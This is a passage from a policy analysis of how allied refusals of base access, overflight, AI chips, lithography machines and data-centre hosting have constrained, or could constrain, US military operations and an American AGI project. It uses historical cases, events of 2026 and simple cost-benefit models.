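Pettyjohn and Kavanagh conclude that alarm about access is exaggerated, but the 90 per cent includes many requests that few governments would refuse, such as those for disaster relief, humanitarian aid and evacuations. Strikes and major combat account for 14 per cent of the requests and 38 per cent of the denials. The first two rows are a better guide than the last for a government planning strikes, although 33 requests is a small sample.

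Allies refuse small strikes more often than large wars, which Pettyjohn and Kavanagh attribute to fear of retaliation. A major war should leave the enemy too weak to hit back at the host, while a punitive strike leaves it angry and still capable. In their case studies, they attribute the French refusal of 1986 to this fear, and the Spanish one to both fear and domestic opposition.

The study also found that permanent American bases do not make a host more likely to agree. Countries without large American bases granted 527 requests and countries with them granted 487, and the numbers of restrictions and denials were similar. But when hosts with bases agreed, they were nearly twice as likely to let combat forces operate. The type of relationship mattered more. Countries whose elites strongly support ties with the United States granted full access 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per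 cent for those interested mainly in payment. Countries with no American presence granted it 91 per cent of the time, so renting a base from a reluctant host seems to buy little reliability in a crisis.

Refusals rarely stopped an operation. In 1996 all of Iraq's neighbours refused to let the United States strike Iraq from their bases, so it fired cruise missiles from ships and from B-52s that had flown from Guam.

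### Requests that nobody made

American officials often sound out a government privately before making a request, and if it seems unwilling they may never ask formally. The dataset then records neither a request nor a refusal, so the requests it does include are disproportionately those that officials expected to succeed.

If officials had dropped another 100 requests that hosts would have refused, counting them as refusals would lower the share granted in full from 90 to 83 per cent and raise the share denied from 5 to 13 per cent. The figure of 100 is illustrative, because nobody knows the real number. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found in declassified documents that such "self-denial" happened but was not pervasive. Those documents would miss cases in which officials thought a request so hopeless that they never wrote it down.

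Their two main examples involve more than the United States expecting a refusal. In 1964 the US Air Force wanted to use Wheelus, its base in Libya, for a hostage rescue in the Congo. The State Department would not let it ask Libya, because the request might have upset negotiations to keep the base. The aircraft flew from the British island of Ascension instead, a longer route that needed another refuelling stop in Africa.

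During the Vietnam War, the United States needed a bomber base closer to Vietnam than Guam. It administered Okinawa and could legally fly from there, but a bombing raid from the island in 1965 caused an outcry in Japan. An American official thought President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines would probably agree to host the bombers, but that he would want a lot in return and face a long fight in his congress. Washington did not formally ask, and eventually turned to Thailand. The bombers began flying from there in mid-1967, about a year and a half after the Joint Staff had recommended finding a closer base. The new base cut roughly ten hours from each mission.

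In these cases Washington changed its behaviour because it feared the political consequences of asking, even though the host might well have said yes. An ally can therefore have some influence without refusing anything, and counting refusals will miss that influence.

The same problem affects the finding that refusals rarely stop operations. Allied consent would matter most when planners abandon an operation because they can't see how to get access, but these cases may leave no request or operation to study.

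### When Washington changes course

A simple test helps separate refusals that change American action from those that only raise its cost. Let V be the value to Washington of its plan, and A the value to Washington of the best alternative that the allies would accept. Let D be the cost that their refusal imposes if Washington goes ahead anyway. Going ahead is then worth V − D and changing course is worth A. Washington should change course only if A is greater than V − D, which is the same as saying that:

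**D > V − A**

V − A is what Washington gives up by changing course. If its plan is worth 100 and the alternative is worth 80, a refusal must reduce the plan's value to Washington by more than 20 to change its decision. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

D usually falls over time. Suppose D is 35 when the ally refuses, and a new base later reduces it to 10. Washington would change course at first, but return to its plan once the base was ready. A refusal that works only until a substitute is ready delays the plan, which may still be valuable if the allies can use the time to reach an agreement. Washington can also choose to wait, and if waiting does it little harm, even a large D may only postpone the plan.

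Both sides of the inequality help explain Project Freedom. D was high because the United States had no quick substitute for Saudi and Kuwaiti airspace. V − A was probably low because Trump could stop the escorts but keep the blockade and continue the talks, which Saudi Arabia supported.

Turkey's refusal in 2003 was a larger military setback for the United States. But Bush had decided to remove Saddam Hussein, and the Turkish deputies offered no other way to do that. V − A was so large that even losing the northern front did not outweigh it. In 1986 Reagan put little value on the consultations that France proposed instead of bombing, and the detour did not prevent the raid.

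An ally can therefore gain leverage by improving A as well as by raising D. If it offers Washington another way to get most of what Washington wants, a modest refusal may be enough, whereas an ally that offers nothing has to impose a loss close to the value of the whole plan.

Nobody can observe V, A or D, so an analyst could choose values after the fact to fit what Washington did. It is safer to estimate them from what was known before the decision, such as the available bases, the time needed to prepare others, and the alternatives on offer. Even then, the test treats Washington as a single careful decision-maker, which overstates how unified and careful it was when it launched Project Freedom.

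### Ignoring the refusal

Washington can also use the territory without permission. This limits D, because a refusal cannot cost Washington more than defying it would.

In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Thailand's prime minister, Kukrit Pramoj, forbade the United States to use Thai bases for a rescue and demanded that its Marines leave. The Americans used the bases anyway, with quiet approval from Thai generals, and recovered the ship and its crew. Protests followed, and during an election campaign Kukrit demanded that American troops accept Thai jurisdiction or leave. The last troops left in the summer of 1976. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh treat this as the typical result of defying a host country, though the end of the Vietnam War was already shrinking the American presence in Thailand.

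Even a small state can make its refusal hard to ignore. In 1958 the United States flew aircraft to Lebanon through Austrian airspace despite Austria's protests, until Austria threatened to shoot them down. The Americans then took a longer route. They also worried that the Soviet Union would use the violations as propaganda.

### When an ally's threat is credible

An ally has its own calculation to make. Let B be the benefit to the ally if Washington changes course, and p the chance that a refusal brings this about. Refusing also has a price. Let k be the ally's direct loss, such as forgone aid or trade, and r the cost of any retaliation. The ally should carry out its threat only if:

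**pB > k + r**

Suppose B is 50 and k + r is 15. If p is 0.2, refusing has an expected benefit of 10, which is less than the 15 the ally would lose. Its threat to refuse is then a bluff, and Washington can ignore it if it knows these numbers. If p is 0.6, the expected benefit is 30 and the threat is credible. The threat becomes worth carrying out once p exceeds 0.3.

Several real refusals fail this test. Spain can hardly have expected to stop the Libya raid in 1986 or the Iran war in 2026, and it risked some American anger both times. It refused because staying out had value whatever Washington did. It avoided responsibility for a war it considered wrong, pleased voters who agreed, and may have reduced the danger of attack. If g is this separate gain, an ally will refuse when pB + g is greater than k + r.

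A large g makes a refusal credible, since the ally would refuse even with no hope of success, but it doesn't indicate whether the refusal will hurt the United States. Spain's refusal in 2026 was entirely credible and had little effect on the war. An ally has leverage only if it is willing to refuse and its refusal would hurt Washington enough to change what it does.

### How joint refusals help

One ally can often substitute for another. Suppose two countries have bases that would serve an American operation equally well, and V − A is 20. If only one refuses, the Americans keep their plan and use the other base at an extra cost of 5. If both refuse, the extra cost is 30, which is more than V − A, so the Americans change their plan.

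Joint action therefore raises p. In the example above, p might be 0.2 for an ally acting alone and 0.6 if a partner joins it. The ally doesn't have to be sure that the partner will join. If it thinks the partner has a chance q of joining, its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.4q, which passes the break-even point of 0.3 once q exceeds 0.25. Since the partner might join and later give in, q has to be the chance that it joins and holds out for long enough.

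The number of states refusing matters less than whether they control all the usable routes, because one consenting state with a well-placed airfield can keep an operation going despite many refusals. In May 2026, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together closed almost every air route from the west into the Gulf, which neither could have done alone. In 1973, ten European allies withheld cooperation from the airlift to Israel, by Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's count, but it continued because Portugal consented.

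Washington can encourage this by asking several countries for access to support the same operation, which Pettyjohn and Kavanagh recommend because it reduces the leverage of each. They also found that governments dislike being the only one to help, since that attracts criticism and retaliation. This could help the allies, because as more of them refuse, the remaining host becomes more conspicuous and may find it harder to continue.

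Joint refusal may also reduce r, because punishing many allies at once is difficult. But Washington can single out the ally most likely to give way. During the 1958 crisis, Israel withdrew permission for American flights to Jordan after a Soviet protest, then restored it within three days of a sharp rebuke from Washington. Saudi Arabia gave way almost as quickly in 2026, reportedly under the threat to withhold interceptors.

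### New Zealand loses its alliance

New Zealand is one of the clearest cases of the United States punishing an ally for a refusal. In 1984 voters elected a Labour government under David Lange, who had promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. Early in 1985 his government turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The ship ran on conventional fuel, but the United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular vessel carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not establish that the *Buchanan* carried none.

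The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty that also includes Australia. It did not impose trade sanctions. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987.

Losing New Zealand's ports did the United States little military harm, since its ships could still use Australia's. But the alternative New Zealand would accept, some assurance about each ship's weapons, threatened the US Navy's worldwide policy of secrecy. V − A was therefore much larger than the value of one port visit, and Washington kept its policy.

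The same concern explains the severity of the punishment. If New Zealand had faced no consequences, voters in Australia, Japan or Denmark might have demanded a similar ban, so Washington was trying to influence those countries as well as New Zealand. An ally that sets a precedent should expect a higher r than its own importance would suggest.

New Zealand kept the ban despite the punishment. The ban was popular, and the opposition National Party accepted it in 1990. New Zealand also faced no obvious enemy nearby, so it could do without the American guarantee more easily than Saudi Arabia could do without interceptors. Relations slowly recovered, and in 2016, with the ban still in force, an American destroyer visited New Zealand for the first time in more than thirty years.

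### Threats and penalties in 2026

The Trump administration threatened allies with many penalties during the Iran war but had carried out far fewer by the beginning of December.

Trump threatened in March to cut off trade with Spain. This would have been awkward because Spain belongs to the EU's single market and the EU negotiates trade for all its members. Later coverage of the dispute is mostly about troops and ships, which suggests, but does not prove, that he dropped the threat.

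In April an American official described to Reuters an internal Pentagon email listing ways to punish allies for refusing access, basing and overflight. According to Business Standard's *Pentagon email floats suspending Spain from Nato over Iran war disagreement*, the options included suspending Spain from NATO and reviewing the American position on Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands. These were options, not decisions. Suspending Spain would have been difficult even with broad support, because NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. Britain's late and conditional consent did not fully protect it, since it was on the list even though American bombers had been flying from Fairford for more than a month.

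Trump also threatened to withdraw troops. When a reporter asked in April whether he would remove forces from Italy and Spain, he replied, "Yeah, probably will", and called Spain "horrible" (Roderick-Fitch, *Pentagon Mum On European Troop Review Timeline As Spain Ousts Socialist PM*). At the end of July, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that about 2,000 troops might leave Spain as a punishment. This report comes secondhand from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *США могут вывести из Испании около двух тысяч военных, пишут СМИ* (2026), so it is weak evidence of what Washington intended.

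In September, NBC News reported that the Pentagon was considering a larger plan to withdraw up to 40,000 troops from Europe, with Germany, Italy and Spain likely to lose the most, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul analizează retragerea a aproape o treime din forțele americane din Europa*. The Romanian broadcaster's headline gives the cut as almost a third of American forces in Europe, but 40,000 would be about half of the roughly 80,000 it says are there. Officials told NBC that nobody had yet made a decision.

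Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the underlying review in June, and the Pentagon planned to release it on 1 December. It missed that date and gave no new one. The position at that point was as follows:

| Penalty | Ally | Position by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending trade | Spain | Threatened in March; no good evidence that it happened |
| Suspension from NATO | Spain | Option in a Pentagon email |
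| Reviewing the American position on the Falklands | Britain | Option in the same email |
| Withdrawing troops | Spain and Italy | Under consideration; review unfinished |
| Withdrawing about 5,000 troops | Germany | Announced, according to Roderick-Fitch |
| Withholding missile interceptors | Saudi Arabia | Reported threat; Saudi Arabia restored access within days |

Germany faced the most definite plan for a withdrawal, although Spain had refused more. Trump may have wanted to punish German leaders for quarrelling with him over the war. But the administration also wanted European countries to pay for more of their own defence, and Hegseth spoke of moving forces to the Western Hemisphere to fight drug cartels. If troops do leave Spain, it will be hard to tell how many would have stayed if Spain had opened its bases.

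The American presence at Rota grew when the sixth destroyer arrived, completing a deployment that the two governments had agreed on before the war. The administration was still considering cuts at the time. In November, Montgomery and Bowman (2026), in *On American destroyers, avoid a self-inflicted wound in Spain*, urged it to keep all six ships there and called any other choice "a gift to America's adversaries". Their appeal suggests that the ships' future was not secure.

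Their argument suggests that retaliation has limits. The destroyers at Rota serve American purposes as well as Spanish ones, so removing them would hurt the United States too. It would also be an odd way to punish a government whose voters dislike the bases. González promised Spaniards a smaller American presence in 1986, so a withdrawal might have helped him. Retaliation works best when the ally badly needs something that Washington can withhold immediately and with little harm to itself, and interceptors fit that description much better than destroyers do.

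Spanish voters voted Sánchez out at the end of November, and Trump called the result a "good thing". It isn't clear whether the refusal contributed to Sánchez's defeat. The result shows that Washington can also outlast a refusal, because a new government may restore the permission without any change in American policy.

### The cases compared

The table applies the test to each case. The judgements in the third and fourth columns are based on the substitutes and alternatives available at the time, and some are uncertain. In particular, nobody outside the two governments knows which targets, if any, the Americans gave up because of Britain's conditions.

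| Case | What the ally mainly wanted | Substitute available in time? | Did D exceed V − A? | American retaliation or loss to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, 1986 | To stay out of the raid | Yes: the route round Spain, with more tankers | No | Lost American tourism in France; no formal penalty |
| New Zealand, from 1985 | To keep nuclear weapons out of its ports | Yes: ports elsewhere | No | Lost its American security guarantee, exercises and some intelligence |
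| Turkey, 2003 | Deputies wanted to keep American troops out; the government wanted a better deal | Partly: a lighter force arrived by air | No | Lost most of the aid on offer and its planned role in northern Iraq |
| Britain, February 2026 | To avoid joining an attack it thought might be illegal | Yes: other bases | No | Its position on the Falklands appeared among the Pentagon's options |
| Spain, 2026 | To stay out of the war | Yes: Fairford and Lajes | No | Several threats, none known to have been carried out by December |
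| Italy, March 2026 | To avoid a combat role without a vote in parliament | Probably | No | Threat of troop withdrawals |
| Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, May 2026 | To stop escorts that might provoke Iran | No, not within days | Probably, for a few days | Reported threat to withhold interceptors from Saudi Arabia |
| Britain's conditions, 1986 and 2026 | To limit what the Americans attacked | Yes in 2026: other bases could cover excluded targets | Unclear; the conditions may have changed little | No known penalty for the conditions themselves |

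## Refusing chips and chipmaking equipment

Saudi Arabia's refusal in May 2026 took effect at once because American escort aircraft needed its airspace for every flight. A refusal of chips would work much more slowly, because chips already delivered would keep working unless the maker had built them to need a renewable licence. Whether a refusal would give allies leverage over an American AGI project depends on how fast the project needs to grow and how soon the United States could find other suppliers.

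The United States has most of the world's AI chips but makes few of them. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Virtually all the chips behind the leading models come from Taiwan, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare.

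### From Dutch machines to finished chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. American companies such as Nvidia design most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, using Dutch lithography machines and many Japanese tools and materials. Korean firms make much of the memory. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package.

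| Stage | Main suppliers | Nearest alternative | Substitution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands): all EUV machines, about 80% of lithography overall | None for EUV | Probably many years |
| Other tools and materials | Japanese firms; shares vary by product | American and European firms, for some products | Varies by product |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan): about 90% of the most advanced chips | TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung, Intel | Two to four years or more for a new factory |
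| Packaging | TSMC, whose method nearly every major AI chip uses | Other packaging firms | Uncertain; TSMC itself has expanded a lot since 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Micron | Several years for new factories |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s invisible hand in the chip race* puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at around 80 per cent.

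Japan's strength is spread over many products. Its firms make photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which lithography machines print, and equipment that applies them. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japanese firms at some steps of chipmaking. But a factory that changes a chemical or a tool has to retest its process, so even an existing alternative takes time to adopt.

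*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, is the source for TSMC's share of about 90 per cent and for most of the substitution times in the table. TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes chips on a four-nanometre process, but the newest AI chips from Nvidia and Google use a more advanced three-nanometre one. TSMC plans five more factories there as part of a $165 billion investment, and customers had booked all of the fourth factory's capacity before construction began. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a designer has to adapt a chip to each manufacturer's process, and neither company could quickly replace TSMC's volume.

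The memory industry has shrunk from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones: Samsung and SK Hynix, which are Korean, and Micron, which is American. Micron could not easily replace both Korean firms. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

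A shortage at one stage of chipmaking can hold up the rest. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of packaging capacity. Aircraft need only one open route, as in the 1973 airlift, but an AI chip needs every stage of production. South Korea could therefore hold up production even if Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands kept cooperating, as long as both Korean memory makers joined the refusal.

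A refusal would also come when American companies have few chips to spare. CNAS argues that in 2026 chip production replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI expansion. TSMC had sold its two-nanometre capacity through 2028, and it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more.

### How fast a chip embargo would take effect

Suppose American compute grows by a factor of g each year, and every supplier stops deliveries today. The existing stock stays the same while the planned stock keeps growing. After t years, the United States would have this share of the compute it had planned to have:

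**share of plan = 1 ÷ gᵗ**

If compute would have tripled every year (g = 3), the United States would have all of its planned compute on the first day of the refusal, 58 per cent after six months and 33 per cent after twelve.

Growth is now probably slower than that. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. This fits its separate estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, because a stock fed by steadily growing sales eventually grows at the same rate as the sales. Earlier growth was faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, and its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts average growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures are global, so applying them to the United States assumes it keeps roughly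 its present share.

Inventories would delay the effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are ready for installation, and notes that they may take longer to come online. American companies could keep expanding on schedule until they had installed all the chips already delivered. If those chips covered L years of growth, the share of plan after that would be 1 ÷ g^(t − L). The last column below uses three months (L = 0.25) for illustration.

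| Time since supply stopped | Tripling each year, no inventories | 2.6 times a year, no inventories | 2.6 times a year, three months of inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 76% | 79% | 100% |
| 6 months | 58% | 62% | 79% |
| 12 months | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| 24 months | 11% | 15% | 19% |

American factories would reduce the loss. If they could still supply a tenth of the planned additions, the figure after a year would be 54 per cent instead of 49. Logic dies from Arizona would help only if the United States also had memory chips and packaging plants.

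The loss would be larger for some uses, such as running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also move data faster. At that rate, stopping supply with no inventories would leave 22 per cent of the planned agent capacity after a year.

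But these figures cover the whole country, and a single AGI project could do much better. Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading AI companies. If supply stopped, a well-funded project could outbid other users for existing chips, or the government could direct chips to it. Suppose the project used a tenth of American compute and needed that amount to quadruple every year, which is about how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Taking over the other nine-tenths would sustain that growth for about 20 months. No government would take all the compute that hospitals, banks and other users need for AI, so 20 months is an upper limit for this example. Still, an embargo would probably hurt other American users well before it slowed a project that Washington considered a priority.

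### Why a machine embargo would take longer

If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC would still have the ones in its factories. Chip output would stop growing only when factories under construction needed machines that had not come. Suppose this took a year and output then stayed level. With planned growth of 2.6 times a year, the share of plan after that first year would be:

**share of plan = (1 + 0.96 × s) ÷ 2.6ˢ**

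Here s is the number of years since output stopped growing. The number 0.96, the natural logarithm of 2.6, expresses the yearly additions as a fraction of the stock at the moment output levels off. Two years after the embargo began, the United States would have about 75 per cent of its planned compute, and after three years 43 per cent. An embargo on the chips themselves would leave it with 15 per cent after two years.

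The real effect could well be smaller. Some growth comes from better chip designs, which need no extra lithography machines. AI companies have also got more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for TSMC's capacity. They could do more of this, although CNAS warns that this option is running out on some production lines.

Refusing to service machines would work faster than refusing to sell them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese factories would get fewer usable chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. Those factories use older machines, so the figure is only a rough guide to what would happen at TSMC.

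The article also shows that a buyer with a long warning can stockpile. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stored enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. An ally that threatened an embargo months in advance would give chipmakers a reason to do the same.

The Netherlands would also have trouble aiming an embargo on chipmaking machines at the United States. If it stopped only shipments to American factories, TSMC could keep making chips for American customers in Taiwan. To reduce that supply, the Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC too, or persuade it not to sell to certain American customers. Cutting off TSMC would affect every country that buys advanced chips, including the Netherlands' allies in Europe.

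### What the United States could do in return

Casteels points out that an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source for ASML's EUV machines. The United States could therefore stop ASML from building EUV machines for anyone by blocking exports of the light source. But it couldn't build the machines itself, because the optics come from Zeiss in Germany.

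The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control products made abroad if they rely on American technology or software. American firms also lead the market in software for designing advanced chips, and Washington could withhold licences for it from Samsung or Taiwanese designers.

These powers can stop a foreign company from selling but can't make it sell to the United States, so they would not replace a missing chip or machine. Washington could use them to retaliate, but that would often deepen the shortage. If ASML lost its light source, for example, TSMC would stop receiving new machines, and American companies would eventually get fewer chips from Taiwan.

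Washington has other ways to retaliate that would harm the United States less. When it wanted the Dutch to restrict sales of older lithography machines to China, it made American support for Ukraine part of the negotiations, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch government agreed to the restrictions in June 2023. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, according to Casteels. Washington could do the same to an ally that withheld chips, though the 2026 order was unrelated to any chip refusal.

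Taiwan and South Korea would risk their security by refusing. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops. Taiwan has no such treaty and depends on American weapons and on the expectation that American forces might defend it against China. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that chip cooperation could strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield" by giving the United States a greater interest in the island's safety. If Taiwan cut off American companies, it would weaken that interest.

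Yet an American threat to abandon Taiwan is hard to carry out while American companies depend on its factories. If China then took or blockaded the island, the United States would lose the same chips for much longer. As production in Arizona grows, it would weaken Taiwan's position by giving the United States a substitute and making the threat more credible. It would reduce Dutch and Japanese leverage less, because factories in Arizona also need machines and materials from those countries.

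ASML also has a commercial reason not to refuse. Asia and the United States accounted for nearly all of its revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025, and Europe for less than 1 per cent. The blogger guywj concludes in *The Limits of Leverage* that having ASML has arguably led others to pressure the Netherlands more. Most restrictions on ASML's exports came from American pressure. The Netherlands may have the advantage in lithography, but it depends on the United States for cloud computing, financial infrastructure and defence, where it has much more to lose.

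### Who could order a refusal

A state can stop exports by denying a licence. EU rules set a common framework for controlling sensitive technology, but each member state decides on its own licences. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to ship the company's most advanced machines to China. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also license sensitive exports under their own laws.

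Since ASML is Dutch, the Netherlands alone would make the decision and face any American retaliation. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) proposes moving such decisions to the EU level to share the harm from any retaliation and make it harder to pressure one government. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), which Schenk wrote with Niclas Poitiers for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, acknowledges that licensing depends on intelligence held by national services and on officials who know the companies, and that the EU often has neither. It suggests a compromise in which national governments keep the final decision but share information and consult one another.

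The EU itself could restrict exports to the United States if Washington first used economic pressure to coerce a member state. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument lets it respond to such pressure, and Bruegel, writing about Trump's demand for Greenland, listed export restrictions among the possible countermeasures. The law would be a poor fit for a demand to inspect an American AI project, since building AGI is not in itself economic coercion.

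Chip companies can refuse to supply a customer without a government order. TSMC already reserves some of its scarce capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. It could give an American AI project fewer chips and call this a business decision. But a company has contracts to honour and shareholders to satisfy, and The Parliament Magazine reports that ASML is wary of becoming a geopolitical tool. A refusal meant to enforce oversight would almost certainly have to come from governments. Three or four of them might have to act together, along with companies that would rather keep selling.

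### China's rare-earth controls

China has already tried cutting off supplies to the United States. Between August 2023 and April 2025, it gradually introduced export controls on critical minerals, including rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons. It then used the controls to restrict supplies to the United States and most other countries. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) reports that soon afterwards Trump lowered tariffs, allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again and rolled back some other technology restrictions. He later allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

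The sequence of events suggests that the cut-off worked, but Nvidia also wanted those sales, and Trump might have allowed them anyway. The permission also had less effect than it might seem. CNAS reports that regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales in March 2026, and Nvidia moved the production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

China had two advantages under the test for when Washington changes course. It imposed a large loss, because American manufacturers had no quick substitute for the minerals, and its demands were easy to meet. Trump could lower a tariff or issue a chip licence within days, and reverse the decision later if China broke its side of the bargain. Letting foreigners inspect and limit an AGI project would be a much larger concession, especially if Washington believed the project would decide its competition with China.

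China also had less to fear from retaliation. It is a rival with its own large military, and it doesn't rely on American protection or American support for Ukraine. The allies have comparable control over chips but are far more vulnerable to retaliation.

A chip shortage can work quickly, as the Netherlands found when it tried to control Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker under Chinese ownership. According to Bruegel, the Dutch government froze the company's assets in autumn 2025 because Nexperia was moving production know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of Nexperia chips cut and packaged in China. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers panicked because they needed them to keep building cars, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. An AI company that stops receiving chips can keep using the ones it has, so pressure on Washington would build more slowly.

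A cut-off also encourages its target to replace the supplier. CNAS recommends Pax Silica, an American initiative to coordinate supply chains with allies, partly as a response to dependence on critical minerals. An ally that refused even once to supply chips could expect Washington to spend heavily on replacing it as a supplier.

### Proposals to use ASML against Washington

European interest in using ASML as leverage grew in 2026, mainly because of the MATCH Act. This bipartisan bill, introduced in Congress in April, would ban companies from selling many lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing them there. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to any machine with an American component, which covers nearly everything ASML builds. ASML's finance chief warned that a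 full servicing ban could reduce its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+.

Several European experts want the EU to prepare a response in advance:

| Proposal | What it would do | When Europe would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bruegel, May 2026 | Protect and build European chokepoints as a "credible retaliation threat" | If others use their own chokepoints against Europe |
| Centre for Future Generations | Prepare a menu of retaliatory measures with triggers agreed in advance, and a fund for affected companies | If another country restricts Europe's access to chips |
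| Gros | Place targeted tariffs on European exports to the United States | If Trump coerces Europe again |

The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* comes closest to a working plan because it specifies a trigger. Gros, in *Europe's Best Tools for Countering Trump*, would raise the price of European goods instead of withholding them, which would do less damage to both sides and be easier to reverse. All three proposals would respond to economic pressure on Europe, and none makes access to chips conditional on how the United States develops AI.

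European governments have been more cautious than the experts. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington, as The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports. He argued that cooperation on export controls should be voluntary. By 30 November the Dutch had won support from the European Commission and other major EU countries, and The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was already preparing in case the bill passed.

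France came closest to an official threat. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively". *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, takes these quotations from Bloomberg. It also quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Neither official threatened in these remarks to withhold ASML's machines from the United States.

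The Netherlands could instead refuse to help Washington restrict China. Umair Ghori, a law academic quoted in Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, argues that even a hint of looser Dutch export controls would shift the balance of leverage. This refusal would be easier to direct at the United States than a machine embargo, and ASML would gain sales instead of losing them. But it would help China build advanced chips, giving the United States a stronger reason to hurry and worsening the reckless race that an ally might want AGI oversight to prevent.

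Washington might also respond by trying to take control of ASML. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario written by European AI researchers as a warning rather than a forecast, Washington tells the Netherlands, France and Germany in 2031 to hand over control of the company or lose access to American computing power (Schaefer 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). *Europe 2031* assumes that Europe has no other leverage by then, so Washington can threaten to cut off something Europe needs every day, while the United States would not feel the loss of ASML's machines for a year or more.

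## Refusing to host data centres

A country that hosts an American developer's data centre has legal authority over the site and its power supply, so it could in principle shut off chips that are already running. A chip supplier can't do this, because it loses control of its chips once it has shipped them. How much a shutdown would hurt an American AGI project depends on how much of the project's compute is abroad and how quickly the developer could do without it.

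### How much compute is abroad

There is no good public figure for how much of the compute used by American frontier developers (the companies building the most advanced models) is outside the United States. Epoch AI has estimated the total compute that several of them use, but not where it is.

The closest available figures cover all users, not only frontier developers. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for the rest of the world, some of which foreign companies and governments use themselves. The share for frontier developers is probably lower, because the five largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all American. However, its tracking covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI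 data centers*, so it may miss smaller foreign sites.

American companies have many places to put chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had the equipment to train models. But the researchers counted regions rather than chips, so a small cluster has the same weight as a huge one.

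### Who controls the sites in the UAE, Norway and Britain

Location is only one part of control over a data centre. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) also ask which country's companies own the data centres and which country's design the chips. The answers differ among the UAE, Norway and Britain, three countries that have hosted or planned sites for American developers.

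Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) and *CoreWeave Norway* (2026). They measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Site | Latest known position | Power and compute | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
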